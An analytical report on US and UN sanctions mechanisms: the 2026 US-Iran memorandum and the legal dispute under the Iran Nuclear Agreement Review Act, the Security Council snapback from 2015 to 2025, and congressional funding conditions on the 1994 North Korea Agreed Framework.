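In 2026 Trump, who had taken the United States out of the JCPOA, signed his own agreement with Iran. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for oil from the Persian Gulf, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. A ceasefire followed in April. On 17 June Trump and Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum of understanding to end the war and start 60 days of negotiations. It was three pages long, compared with about 150 for the 2015 JCPOA.

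The memorandum required both sides to take several steps immediately. They were to stop fighting, the United States was to begin lifting its blockade, the Treasury was to issue waivers for Iranian oil exports, and Iran was to use its "best efforts" to give ships safe passage through the strait. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and promised to keep its nuclear programme as it was. In return, the United States promised to impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces to the region.

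The negotiators left the harder questions for a final deal, including the end of all American sanctions, the release of frozen Iranian funds, and what would happen to the enriched uranium. At a minimum, Iran was to dilute the uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The officials who read the draft to journalists said it would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

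Apart from that mention of the IAEA, the memorandum contained no verification arrangements. It also had no procedure for settling disputes, which became a problem within three weeks. It reversed the order of the 2015 deal, under which the main sanctions relief started only after inspectors had verified Iran's nuclear steps. This time Iran could sell oil before the two sides had agreed on any new nuclear limits.

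### Submission to Congress and the oil licence

On 3 June, before the signing, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the administration would comply with the Act once it had a deal, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *اتفاق إيران في مرمى «الكونغرس»* (2026) reports. Rubio had been one of the Act's leading supporters as a senator.

The White House sent the memorandum to Congress on 18 June, well within the five-day limit. In International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*, Orde Kittrie, formerly the State Department's lead lawyer on nuclear affairs, lists what was missing:

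- **The president's certification.** Trump had not certified that the agreement met American non-proliferation objectives.
- **The verification assessment.** Rubio had not reported on how well the United States could check Iran's compliance.
- **The related documents.** Vice President JD Vance had spoken of "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, some written and some oral. The envoy Steve Witkoff had reportedly mentioned a side letter inviting the IAEA to inspect Iran's nuclear sites.

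The verification assessment would have been awkward to write, since the memorandum contained so little verification to assess.

If the Act applied, Trump could not relax any statutory sanction under the memorandum until 18 July. On 22 June the Treasury issued General License X, which allowed Iran to produce, deliver and sell oil for 60 days. Kittrie and a former Treasury official wrote *Treasury License for Iranian Petroleum Is Unwise* (2026) for FDD, an institute that favours pressure on Iran. The paper estimates that the licence freed about 67 million barrels of stranded oil, worth $8 to $9 billion. The licence also let buyers pay the Iranian government in dollars. According to FDD, the administration was not enforcing two of the oil sanctions laws but had not formally waived either. The Act bans non-enforcement as well as waivers, because during the review a president may not "refrain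 from applying" statutory sanctions under the agreement.

The administration relied on an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, but did not publish it. Vance said the opinion left officials "quite confident" that they could lift the oil sanctions temporarily without going to Congress, according to Semafor. The White House has not explained why it sent Congress the memorandum if the Act did not apply. Gibson Dunn could not tell whether the White House meant to comply with the Act.

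The opinion is secret, so outsiders have had to guess at its arguments. In Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith considers the likely ones and rejects them. The administration might argue that the memorandum was only a plan for later talks, as some Republican senators did. Goldsmith answers that Iran had promised to immediately forgo nuclear weapons and freeze its programme. The administration might also argue that Congress wrote the Act only for the 2015 deal. Goldsmith thinks this may be its best argument, because parts of the Act mention the earlier negotiations by name, but the Act's main duties cover any agreement related to Iran's nuclear programme.

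A third possible argument is that a waiting period unconstitutionally interferes with the president's exclusive power over diplomacy. The Justice Department could say this, as it did over the Open Skies Treaty. Goldsmith replies that the president can waive these sanctions only because Congress lets him. He knows of no Supreme Court decision that allows a president to use a power granted by statute while ignoring the conditions attached to it. Goldsmith's position seems stronger, because the Act only stopped Trump from using a power Congress had given him for a month, and left him free to talk to Iran and even sign the memorandum.

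Goldsmith still expected the administration to go ahead, because nobody was likely to stop it. Trump's party controlled both houses of Congress, so Congress was very unlikely to reject the memorandum over his veto. A court would hear a lawsuit only from someone the waivers had directly harmed, and Goldsmith doubted that members of Congress would qualify. Companies competing with Iranian oil sellers might have a better claim, but they would have to prove that the waivers caused their losses.

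### Whether to repeal the Act or enforce it

Bridgeman agreed that the licence would break the law, and concluded that Congress should repeal the Act, or at least amend it to allow sanctions relief during the review. Under the existing Act, she thought, the president could either ignore it, which would damage the rule of law, or obey it and withhold the relief he had just promised, which might restart the war. The Act's exemption for the interim deal of 2013 did not cover a ceasefire. She added that this was a good time to change the law, since the president's party controlled both houses.

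Kittrie wanted Congress to insist that the administration follow the Act. He and Duncan Hollis, both former State Department lawyers, disagree about Iran policy, but their Small Wars Journal article, *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026), argues that the administration must either follow the Act or explain why it doesn't apply. FDD also argues that a final deal would need new laws, which Congress would be more willing to pass if it had been involved from the start.

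Paragraph 7 of the memorandum supports this argument, because in it the United States promised to end "all types of sanctions" on Iran as part of the final deal. A president can waive many of these sanctions for months at a time, but ending them is much harder. Gibson Dunn gives the example of a 2010 law's sanctions for human rights abuses, which the president cannot waive even temporarily. They end only if he certifies that Iran has, among other things, freed all its political prisoners and investigated past abuses. Unless Iran met these conditions, Trump would need an act of Congress to keep his promise.

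Bridgeman's objection to the waiting period is weaker for a long-term nuclear agreement that took months to negotiate. An exception for short, reversible sanctions relief during a ceasefire would meet her main concern, and Congress would still review anything permanent.

### Fifteen days of relief

The ceasefire was unstable from the start. The two sides exchanged attacks in June and then agreed to stop, a US official said in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. On 7 July the British military reported that projectiles had hit three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Within hours the Treasury revoked the oil licence, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil* (2026). JNS's *US reimposes oil sanctions on Iran* reports that the Treasury gave Iran and its customers until 17 July to complete existing deals.

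American officials blamed Iran for the attacks. *US revokes license authorizing sale of Iranian oil* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that one of them called the memorandum "entirely performance-based", meaning that Iran would benefit only if it behaved well. Iran's foreign ministry called the revocation a gross violation of the memorandum's promise on oil and further proof of American "unreliability", according to Sputnik's *Iran Condemns US for Revoking Its License for Oil Sale* (2026). The memorandum gave no independent body the authority to decide which side had broken it first.

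The licence had lasted 15 days. Even the period for completing old deals ended a day before the review under the Act would have finished. If Trump had followed the Act, Iran would have received no relief from the statutory oil sanctions before the memorandum collapsed. Supporters of the Act can argue that the wait would have prevented a premature concession. Bridgeman could answer that the ceasefire might have failed sooner without the concession. The events of July are consistent with both views.

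Trump notified Congress that military action had restarted on 7 July. By 22 July American forces had struck Iran on 12 consecutive nights. The next day the House voted 214 to 208 for a resolution rebuking the president over the war, but a separate attempt to make him withdraw American forces failed in the Senate, 47 to 49, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*.

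The 60 days for negotiation ran out in August. A senior Iranian official said the two governments were by then not discussing an extension, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*. In September Iran sent Washington seven conditions through Qatar and insisted that the United States meet them before any talks. On 15 November Hassan Qashqavi, the spokesman for the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said the United States had abandoned the agreement and there was nothing left to discuss, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026). He did not speak for the government, and he added that diplomacy was still possible.

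The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that at the start of December 2026 the talks were still deadlocked and the American blockade was in force. Iran refuses to readmit inspectors while the war continues. European and Western officials cited in Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) believe Iran has probably buried much of its highly enriched uranium deep inside a mountain near Natanz.

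The dispute is now mostly about who moves first. Iran wants the blockade lifted, its frozen funds released and its oil sales restored before it discusses its nuclear programme. Washington wants both sides to act at the same time, with nuclear commitments it can verify from the outset. Iran has reason to be wary of American promises because the United States has attacked it twice during negotiations. The Treasury can also cancel sanctions relief within a day, which gives Iran another reason to ask for its benefits first.

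Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. They will be able to examine any new nuclear agreement that Trump submits, but he can still veto a resolution of disapproval. Most of their influence would come from the 30-day wait, if Trump observes it, and from the laws that a final deal would need.

### Whether certification delayed the exit or invited it

Defenders of periodic certification can point to how long Trump took to leave the 2015 deal. In 2017, he announced 132 days after taking office that he would leave the Paris Agreement, which had no certification. He took 473 days to announce his withdrawal from the Iran deal, and signed two certificates in the meantime for an agreement he despised. On this reading, the Act slowed him down by making him state openly why a working agreement should end. It also let him denounce the deal in October 2017 without leaving it.

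The delay may have had other causes. Leaving the Iran deal meant restoring sanctions on companies from allied countries, a drawback that the Paris withdrawal did not have. Several of Trump's senior advisers also wanted to stay in the Iran deal, including Tillerson, whom he dismissed two months before leaving it. Trump chose to give his reasons for refusing to certify, which the Act did not require.

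Critics read the same events as evidence that certification gave the deal's opponents a regular occasion to attack it. The record of 2017 largely supports them. Every 90 days the president had to endorse the deal or publicly refuse to, whether or not anything had changed in Iran. In July he predicted he would refuse in October, before inspectors had gathered the evidence for that period. His refusal forced a national debate about ending the agreement, although Iran was complying with it.

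But abolishing certification would not have removed the regular deadlines, because the waivers had their own. The waiver deadlines were also more dangerous to the deal, because relief ended if a president did nothing, whereas after a missed certification it continued unless Congress acted. Trump withdrew four days before a waiver deadline. A longer waiver would probably have protected the deal better than any change to the certificate, although a president determined to leave could still have revoked it.

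The 2026 memorandum lasted less than three weeks before the Treasury revoked its main economic benefit, and no periodic certificate ever fell due. The same president granted and revoked the relief, so there was no change of government. A ceasefire in the middle of a war is also a poor comparison for a settled agreement, so the episode provides little evidence about whether certification would have helped. It confirms that a president can cancel relief faster than any procedure in the Act could begin.

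Congress could have made the president's reasons matter more in 2017. Before Trump withheld the certificate, the Arms Control Association suggested that members of both parties write to the administration to set out the evidence they would expect if he did so, including access to intelligence, and commit in advance to a public hearing. Congress could amend the Act to require a president who withholds the certificate to name the condition that Iran had failed and attach the inspectors' findings. The president could still call the bargain disproportionate, but if Iran was complying, the attached findings would show it.

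## The United Nations snapback on Iran, 2015 to 2025

When President Trump left the Iran deal in 2018, he could bring back only American sanctions. The separate sanctions that the United Nations Security Council had imposed on Iran between 2006 and 2010 remained lifted. Under the procedure for restoring them, which diplomats call the snapback, the UN sanctions return after a participant in the deal complains about Iran, unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. The rules are in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal and has its text attached. Every Council member, including Russia and China, voted for the resolution, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

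### The reversed veto

A Security Council resolution needs votes in favour from nine of the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. If the Council had simply lifted the sanctions, restoring them would have taken a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. The snapback avoids this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto restores them.

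| | Ordinary vote | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council votes on | Restoring the sanctions | Keeping them lifted |
| If no resolution passes | They stay lifted | They return |
| Effect of a veto | Protects Iran | Brings the sanctions back |

Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal and paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution lay down the steps:

1. A participant that believes another is breaking its commitments refers the dispute to the Joint Commission, which has 15 days to settle it.
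2. Foreign ministers can take another 15 days. A three-member advisory board may give a non-binding opinion in the same period, and the Commission then has up to five days to consider it.
3. If the dispute is still unresolved and the complaining state considers it "significant non-performance", that state can notify the Security Council.
4. Within 30 days the Council must vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one in the first ten days, the Council's president must do so.
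5. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The procedure takes about 65 days unless the participants agree to extend it. Britain, France or the United States can restore the sanctions alone by complaining and then vetoing the resolution that would keep them lifted. Germany can also complain, but it has no veto, so it needs a permanent member to veto the resolution or enough other Council members to withhold their votes. The Council can "decide otherwise" before the deadline, but that also takes a resolution, which a permanent member can veto.

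Under paragraph 11, the complaining state only has to believe that Iran's conduct amounts to significant non-performance. It does not have to prove this or obtain a finding from the IAEA. An American president had similar freedom in deciding whether to certify the deal to Congress, but if he did not certify it, US sanctions stayed lifted unless Congress acted. A complaint to the Security Council restores UN sanctions unless the Council acts to prevent it.

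Two clauses limit the procedure. If the complaining state tells the Council within the 30 days that Iran has resolved the problem, the sanctions stay lifted. Restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts that companies signed with Iran while the relief lasted, provided they were consistent with the deal.

### Iran's remedy

The snapback protected the governments that had lifted sanctions, but it gave Iran nothing comparable if one of those governments broke its commitments. Iran could take a dispute to the Joint Commission and the foreign ministers. Notifying the Security Council would have been pointless, because the Council's procedure could only restore sanctions on Iran.

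Iran's remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments. Paragraph 36 of the deal allows a participant with an unresolved complaint to do this "in whole or in part". Iran had also declared in the text that it would treat restored American or UN sanctions as grounds for doing so. Starting in 2019, it stopped meeting its commitments in steps.

Iran and the European participants have never agreed on whether these steps were a breach or a remedy. Iran's envoy told the Security Council in September 2025 that his country had not breached the deal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. That claim is hard to defend unless the extra enrichment counts as a lawful response to the American withdrawal. France's envoy said that Iran had chosen to stop implementing its commitments. The deal gave no one the authority to settle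 the question, since even the advisory board's opinion would have been non-binding. Iran therefore gave the Europeans grounds for a complaint when it used its one remedy against Washington.

### The American attempt of 2020

The Trump administration first tried an ordinary vote, asking the Council on 14 August 2020 to extend restrictions on arms sales to Iran. According to *United States Fails to Secure Multilateral Snapback Sanctions Against Iran* (2021), two members voted in favour, two voted against and 11 abstained. Six days later the administration turned to the snapback, which needed no votes in favour.

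Other governments answered that the United States could no longer use the snapback, because only a "JCPOA participant State" may complain under paragraph 11 and the United States had left the deal two years earlier. In *Letter dated 21 August 2020*, the American ambassador, Craft (2020), replied that paragraph 10 of the resolution lists the United States by name as a participant. She argued that the Council could have limited the right to states "currently" taking part but had not, and that only a new resolution could change the list. She added that the deal's commitments were political and had no legal force, so the United States had broken no law by leaving and had forfeited no rights.

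A group of international lawyers took the opposite view in Völkerrechtsblog's *Note on The United States' Claim to Activate the Snapback Mechanism* (2020). They argued that states became participants by choosing to join the deal, not through the resolution, which only attached certain rights to that status. On this reading, the United States gave up those rights when it stopped being a participant.

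Craft's reading fits the wording of paragraph 10, but the procedure better supports the lawyers' reading. Paragraph 37 of the deal requires a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the deal's dispute procedure, and a state that has left the deal can hardly make any. The American notification cited the European participants' failed efforts instead. Trump's order of May 2018 was also hard to reconcile with Craft's reading, because it had told the secretary of state to "cease the participation of the United States in the JCPOA".

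Thirteen of the Council's 15 members, all except the United States and the Dominican Republic, sent letters opposing the American move, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Indonesia (2020) wrote that the American letter did not count as a notification. Indonesia then held the Council's presidency, and its ambassador said he could take no further action without consensus, so he did not put a resolution to a vote. Secretary-General António Guterres said he could not act either, because it was uncertain whether the process had begun.

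Craft had argued that the lack of a vote did not matter because the sanctions return whenever the Council fails to adopt a resolution. On 19 September the United States announced that nearly all UN sanctions were back in force and threatened to penalise anyone who ignored them. ASIL's *The Controversy about the Iranian Nuclear Sanctions Snapback* reports that other governments "broadly ignored" the claim. The United States could still punish foreign companies under its own laws, but it could not make the Council treat the six old resolutions as binding again.

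Trump's problem was partly that he had left the deal before trying to use the snapback. Until he withdrew in May 2018, the United States was indisputably a participant. It could have gone through the dispute procedure, complained to the Council and vetoed the resolution to continue the relief, even though inspectors were reporting that Iran kept to the limits. The snapback thus let each new government in Washington, London or Paris end UN sanctions relief for everyone, as long as it did so before leaving the deal.

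### The European complaint of 2025

Britain, France and Germany (the E3) had stayed in the deal. On 14 January 2020 they referred Iran's enrichment to the Joint Commission, the first time anyone had used the dispute procedure. The participants soon extended the 15-day deadline, and on 4 February they extended it indefinitely, as Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows. The E3 left their complaint pending for more than five years while they tried to revive the deal, but talks in 2021 and 2022 failed.

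Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and the right to restore the sanctions would expire with it. The Council's stage takes 30 days, so the E3 had to complain by mid-September. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) points out that a complaint in August would also finish the process before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. That was a sensible precaution, given how Indonesia had used the presidency in 2020.

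In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its inspection obligations. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. In July the E3 offered to extend the October deadline if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not take up the offer.

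On 28 August the three governments' UN envoys, Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025), in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*, sent the Council a formal complaint from their foreign ministers. It relied on IAEA reports for its main charges:

- In May 2025 Iran held about 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, against a limit of 300. The stock included 408.6 kilograms at 60 per cent.
- Iran was enriching uranium at Fordow, an underground site where the deal prohibited it.
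- It was running more advanced centrifuges than the deal allowed, and inspectors could no longer keep track of how many it had made.
- It had stopped applying the extra inspection rules it had accepted in 2015.

The Council voted on 19 September on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. On 26 September the Council voted on a draft that Russia and China had proposed in August, which would have extended the deal and the resolution by six months, to 18 April 2026, to allow more time for talks. Other members objected that the draft required nothing of Iran in return. The United Nations' *Non-proliferation* (2025) gives the same tally for this vote, and every member voted as it had the week before.

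The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September, which was 8 p.m. on the 27th in New York (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*, 2025). Accounts differ on the date because of this time difference.

The resolution to continue the relief fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so Britain, France and the United States didn't need their vetoes to block it. The default rule made the difference, because in an ordinary vote to restore the sanctions, the nine members that opposed continuing the relief would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution.

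The American envoy told the Council on 19 September that the pre-2015 sanctions would return at the end of the 30 days. This is hard to reconcile with the position of Trump's first administration, which had insisted that they returned in 2020.

### Objections to the European complaint

Iran, Russia and China called the European complaint invalid, partly on grounds similar to those the E3 had used against Washington. In a July letter to the Council, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the E3 had forfeited their status as participants through "flagrant violations" of the deal. Iran argued that they had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits after the American withdrawal and had kept some of their own sanctions.

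The argument is weaker against the E3, who had never announced that they were leaving. The most awkward fact for them is that when some restrictions on Iran expired in October 2023, they kept national sanctions in place because Iran was not complying. They could answer that paragraph 36 lets a participant with an unresolved complaint stop meeting some of its commitments, and that their own complaint had been pending since 2020. But Iran relies on much the same right to justify its enrichment.

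Iran and Russia also objected on procedural grounds. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) said that the complaint violated the deal's dispute procedure, and Russia argued that the E3 had never exhausted it. A full dispute takes 35 days before the Council's 30-day period begins, and only 51 days remained between 28 August and the expiry date. The E3 therefore could not easily have started again and had to rely on their 2020 referral.

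Britain's envoy told the Council that the resolution required only a notification. The resolution's text supports this, since paragraph 10 "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures but does not require it. Paragraph 37 of the deal requires the complaining state to describe its efforts to resolve the dispute. The E3's letter did so in detail, listing meetings at official and ministerial level from 2020 onwards. It is less clear whether those meetings exhausted a procedure that the participants had extended indefinitely.

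This dispute also determines whether the resolution expired. Paragraph 8 of the resolution ends all its provisions on 18 October 2025 and removes the Iranian nuclear issue from the Council's agenda. Paragraph 9 cancels that expiry if the snapback has already restored the old sanctions. If the complaint was valid, the resolution did not expire and the old sanctions are binding; otherwise, the old sanctions ended for good in October. In their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025), the E3 took the first position and said that the Russian and Chinese claims had "no legal basis". No court has ruled on the dispute.

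### Whether the snapback is automatic

Politics can affect the snapback even though it needs no vote in favour. Its wording and 30-day clock were the same in 2020 and 2025, but the results were very different.

| | United States, 2020 | Britain, France and Germany, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 20 August | 28 August |
| Main objection | It had left the deal | They had broken the deal and skipped the dispute procedure |
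| Response in the Council | 13 of 15 members opposed the move | 9 members voted against continuing relief, 4 in favour |
| Council president | Took no action | Held the vote |
| UN officials | Took no action | Notified all member states that the sanctions were back |
| Outcome | Other governments broadly ignored the claim | Most Council members treat the sanctions as binding; Russia and China do not |

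The snapback countdown starts only when a valid complaint arrives, and the resolution names nobody to decide whether a complaint is valid. In practice, the Council's president, UN officials and the other member states decided by acting on the complaint or ignoring it. The Europeans had the stronger legal case, which probably helped them win support. They also needed a president who would hold the vote, so they timed their complaint to avoid a vote while Russia held the presidency.

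The reversed veto still achieved its main purpose. Russia and China agreed to it in 2015, and when they opposed the sanctions ten years later, their vetoes could not stop UN officials from recording the old resolutions as back in force. Their opposition had more effect on enforcement.

### Sanctions without a working committee

The restored resolutions prohibit Iran from enriching uranium at all. They also freeze assets, restrict finance and shipping, ban arms deals with Iran and target its ballistic missile programme. The UN Secretariat notified every member state and put the list of sanctioned people and companies back online.

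Two bodies were supposed to oversee the sanctions: a committee of the Council's 15 members, named the 1737 Committee after one of the old resolutions, and a panel of independent experts to investigate violations. In August 2025 Security Council Report relayed analysts' warnings that Russia and China might obstruct both, and they did. The committee is supposed to report to the Council every 90 days. When the United States scheduled a meeting for this purpose in March 2026, Russia and China objected that there were no sanctions to discuss. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* reports that the Council voted 11 to 2 to go ahead, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Russia and China could not veto the decision because it was procedural. But the committee still could not work, because its members could not agree on a chair.

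The expert panel never had any members. In April 2026 the Secretariat proposed eight candidates, but China and Russia rejected them, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to renew the panel's one-year mandate. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that this ended the mandate for independent monitoring.

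Under the snapback, no permanent member could veto the return of sanctions, but renewing the panel that monitored them took an ordinary resolution, which Russia or China could veto. A more durable design would have kept the panel and its mandate in place until the Council voted to end them.

Without a working committee or panel, no UN body can establish which states are applying the sanctions. The United States, Britain and France say the measures bind every UN member, and Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Panama and Bahrain have supported the sanctions or the committee's work. But a government's public statements are weak evidence of what its country's banks and customs officers do. Britain accuses Russia of helping Iran evade the sanctions and of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine. The American envoy said the panel would have exposed prohibited defence cooperation between Iran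 and its partners.

The United States has continued to penalise Iran through its own laws. On the day of the veto it announced measures against two companies that it accused of helping Iran evade sanctions, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). It could have done this without the snapback. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that by October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the UN sanctions. The UN sanctions on North Korea also remained legally in force after a Russian veto ended 14 years of expert monitoring of them in March 2024.

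### What the threat achieved

Iran had already shut inspectors out after the bombing of June 2025, so the snapback did not cause the loss of access, but it did not restore it either. A year after the sanctions returned, inspectors still could not verify what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. In September 2026 the IAEA referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The Council's committee on Iran could not function at the time.

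The best evidence that the threat influenced Iran comes from the 30 days before the sanctions returned. On 9 September 2025, 12 days after the European complaint, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo. Iran Watch's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the UN Security Council vote* (2025) confirms the date. Algeria welcomed the agreement as a step towards renewed cooperation. Ten days after the signing, Britain's envoy told the Council that Iran had still not met the E3's conditions. The timing suggests that the threat pushed Iran towards an agreement, though Iran may also have wanted to reduce the risk of further attacks.

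Before then the threat seems to have done little to slow enrichment. The E3 began the dispute procedure in January 2020, when Iran's stock was only slightly over the limit (372 kilograms, according to a November 2019 IAEA report). By May 2025 the stock was more than 20 times larger. The E3 could have complained to the Council at any point in those years.

They had reasons to wait. American sanctions had already cost Iran much of its foreign business, so UN sanctions would have added less pressure than in 2015. The snapback also restores all the old resolutions together, so it offered no smaller penalty for a smaller breach. Using it would have given Iran grounds to abandon its remaining commitments, and Iranian officials warned that Iran might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis for all inspections in the country. Iran could therefore exceed the limits gradually and expect that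 no single step would seem serious enough to justify the snapback.

The approaching expiry date changed this calculation. The E3 would lose their last threat after 18 October 2025, so they had to choose whether to use it, extend it or let it expire, much as the American waiver deadlines had forced a decision in 2018.

The snapback's reversed veto can restore UN sanctions but cannot lift them. Most of the Council regards the restored sanctions as binding. Even if Iran and the Western powers reach a new agreement, ending the sanctions would take an ordinary resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto.

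## Certification as a condition of funding: North Korea and Russia

President Trump's refusal to certify the Iran deal in 2017 did not end Iran's sanctions relief at first, because the sanctions waivers did not depend on the 90-day certificate. When the United States pays for its side of an agreement, Congress can make a refusal take effect at once by forbidding the government to spend the money until the president certifies that the other side meets certain conditions.

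In the spring of 2002, President George W. Bush refused two certifications of this kind within a few weeks, one for North Korea, which he had just called part of an "axis of evil", and one for Russia, with which he was about to sign an arms reduction treaty. American fuel oil kept flowing to North Korea because the law allowed the president to waive the certification requirement. The law on Russia had no such waiver, so new American-funded work on dismantling Russian missiles and submarines stopped.

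### The Agreed Framework of 1994

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Niksch, 2002), North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, 60 miles from the capital, that could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. It was building two larger reactors that together could have made enough for nearly 30. North Korea agreed to freeze work on all three reactors under IAEA inspection. It also agreed to leave in storage about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for four or five bombs.

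In return, North Korea was to get two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium led by the United States, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, was to supply both.

President Clinton concluded the framework without a vote in Congress, but he needed Congress to pay for the oil. The annual cost of the oil rose from about $30 million in 1995 to more than $100 million. On 8 November 1994, 18 days after the signing, Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in 40 years, and many of them opposed the deal. They would have struggled to cancel it over Clinton's veto. But Congress had to approve new money for the oil every year, so if it did nothing, KEDO got no American funds.

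One bill introduced in the new U.S. Congress would have required the president to certify that North Korea was fully complying with its IAEA inspection agreement. The bill did not become law, and Congress attached its conditions to the annual spending acts instead.

### Conditions on the oil money

The early conditions were modest. In *Memorandum on the Certification of North Korea*, Clinton (1997) certified that North Korea was complying with the framework, was helping to store its used fuel safely and had not significantly diverted American aid.

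In August 1998 North Korea test-fired a three-stage rocket. American officials also suspected that it was building a secret underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ni. That autumn Congress added conditions to the funding and required two rounds of certification. For the first, according to the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 99-16* (1999), Clinton had to certify, among other things, that the United States was "fully engaged" in trying to impede North Korea's missile programme. For the second, he certified in *Memorandum on the Korean Energy Development Organization* that the two governments had agreed on how to settle American concerns about underground construction. He also certified "significant progress" on reducing the missile threat, although the framework was a deal about nuclear reactors.

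By 2000 Clinton could no longer certify that North Korea met every condition for funding. Clinton (2000), in *Memorandum on U.S. Contribution to the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*, certified that North Korea was complying with all provisions of the framework, but waived the condition that it was not trying to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. Sokolski (2000) reports that the president told Congress at the time about possible evidence of a covert weapons programme. The president waived the condition that North Korea had ended its nuclear weapons programme for a second instalment of that year's money, according to JURIST's *U.S. Contribution to the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. The determination in JURIST's *U.S. Contribution to the Korea Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)* waived three of the eight conditions in the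 following year's act.

| Fiscal year | North Korean compliance with the framework | Conditions waived | Money released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Certified | None | Not stated |
| 1999 | Certified | None | Not stated |
| 2000 | Certified | Three, including those on enrichment and on ending the weapons programme | Up to $35 million |
| 2001 | Certified | Three of eight | Up to $55 million |
| 2002 | Not certified | All three | Up to $95 million |

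### The refusal and the break

The Bush administration's main complaint in early 2002 was about timing. The framework did not require North Korea to satisfy the IAEA fully until the new reactors were ready for their nuclear components, which officials expected by 2005. But the IAEA had said it would need three to four years to check North Korea's past activities, so the administration insisted that the work begin at once. Officials told VOA that North Korea was delaying inspections and had not accounted for all its nuclear material.

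On 1 April, *Presidential Determination No. 2002–12* (Bush, 2002) waived every condition, including North Korea's compliance with the framework. Bush declared that paying for the oil was "vital to the national security interests of the United States". Niksch reports that officials presented the waiver as an added warning to North Korea. It had no practical effect on the bargain. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), an American envoy attended the ground-breaking ceremony for the two reactors on 7 August and repeated the warning there.

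The break came that autumn over uranium enrichment. On 16 October the administration announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret enrichment programme when Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly confronted them with American evidence. North Korea later denied having admitted this. According to Niksch, American intelligence had been collecting signs of such a programme since 1998, and North Korea had reportedly built it with Pakistani help.

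On 14 November KEDO announced that it would suspend the oil from December. Japan and South Korea had been reluctant to move so quickly, but the United States secured the decision. In response, North Korea first barred foreigners from monitoring how it used the oil, then reopened the Yongbyon plants, expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that North Korea could openly produce nuclear weapons within six months. The Congressional Research Service also noted that by April North Korea was claiming that it already had nuclear weapons and had nearly finished extracting the plutonium from the 8,000 fuel rods.

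### What certification contributed to the break

Oil deliveries continued for eight months after Bush refused to certify. KEDO's members stopped them after the enrichment disclosure. Shortly after the signing in 1994, Secretary of State Warren Christopher, Secretary of Defense William Perry and the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, had all told Congress that secret nuclear activity would end the American obligations. The confrontation of October 2002 would therefore probably have ended the deliveries even if Congress had never made the funding conditional on certification.

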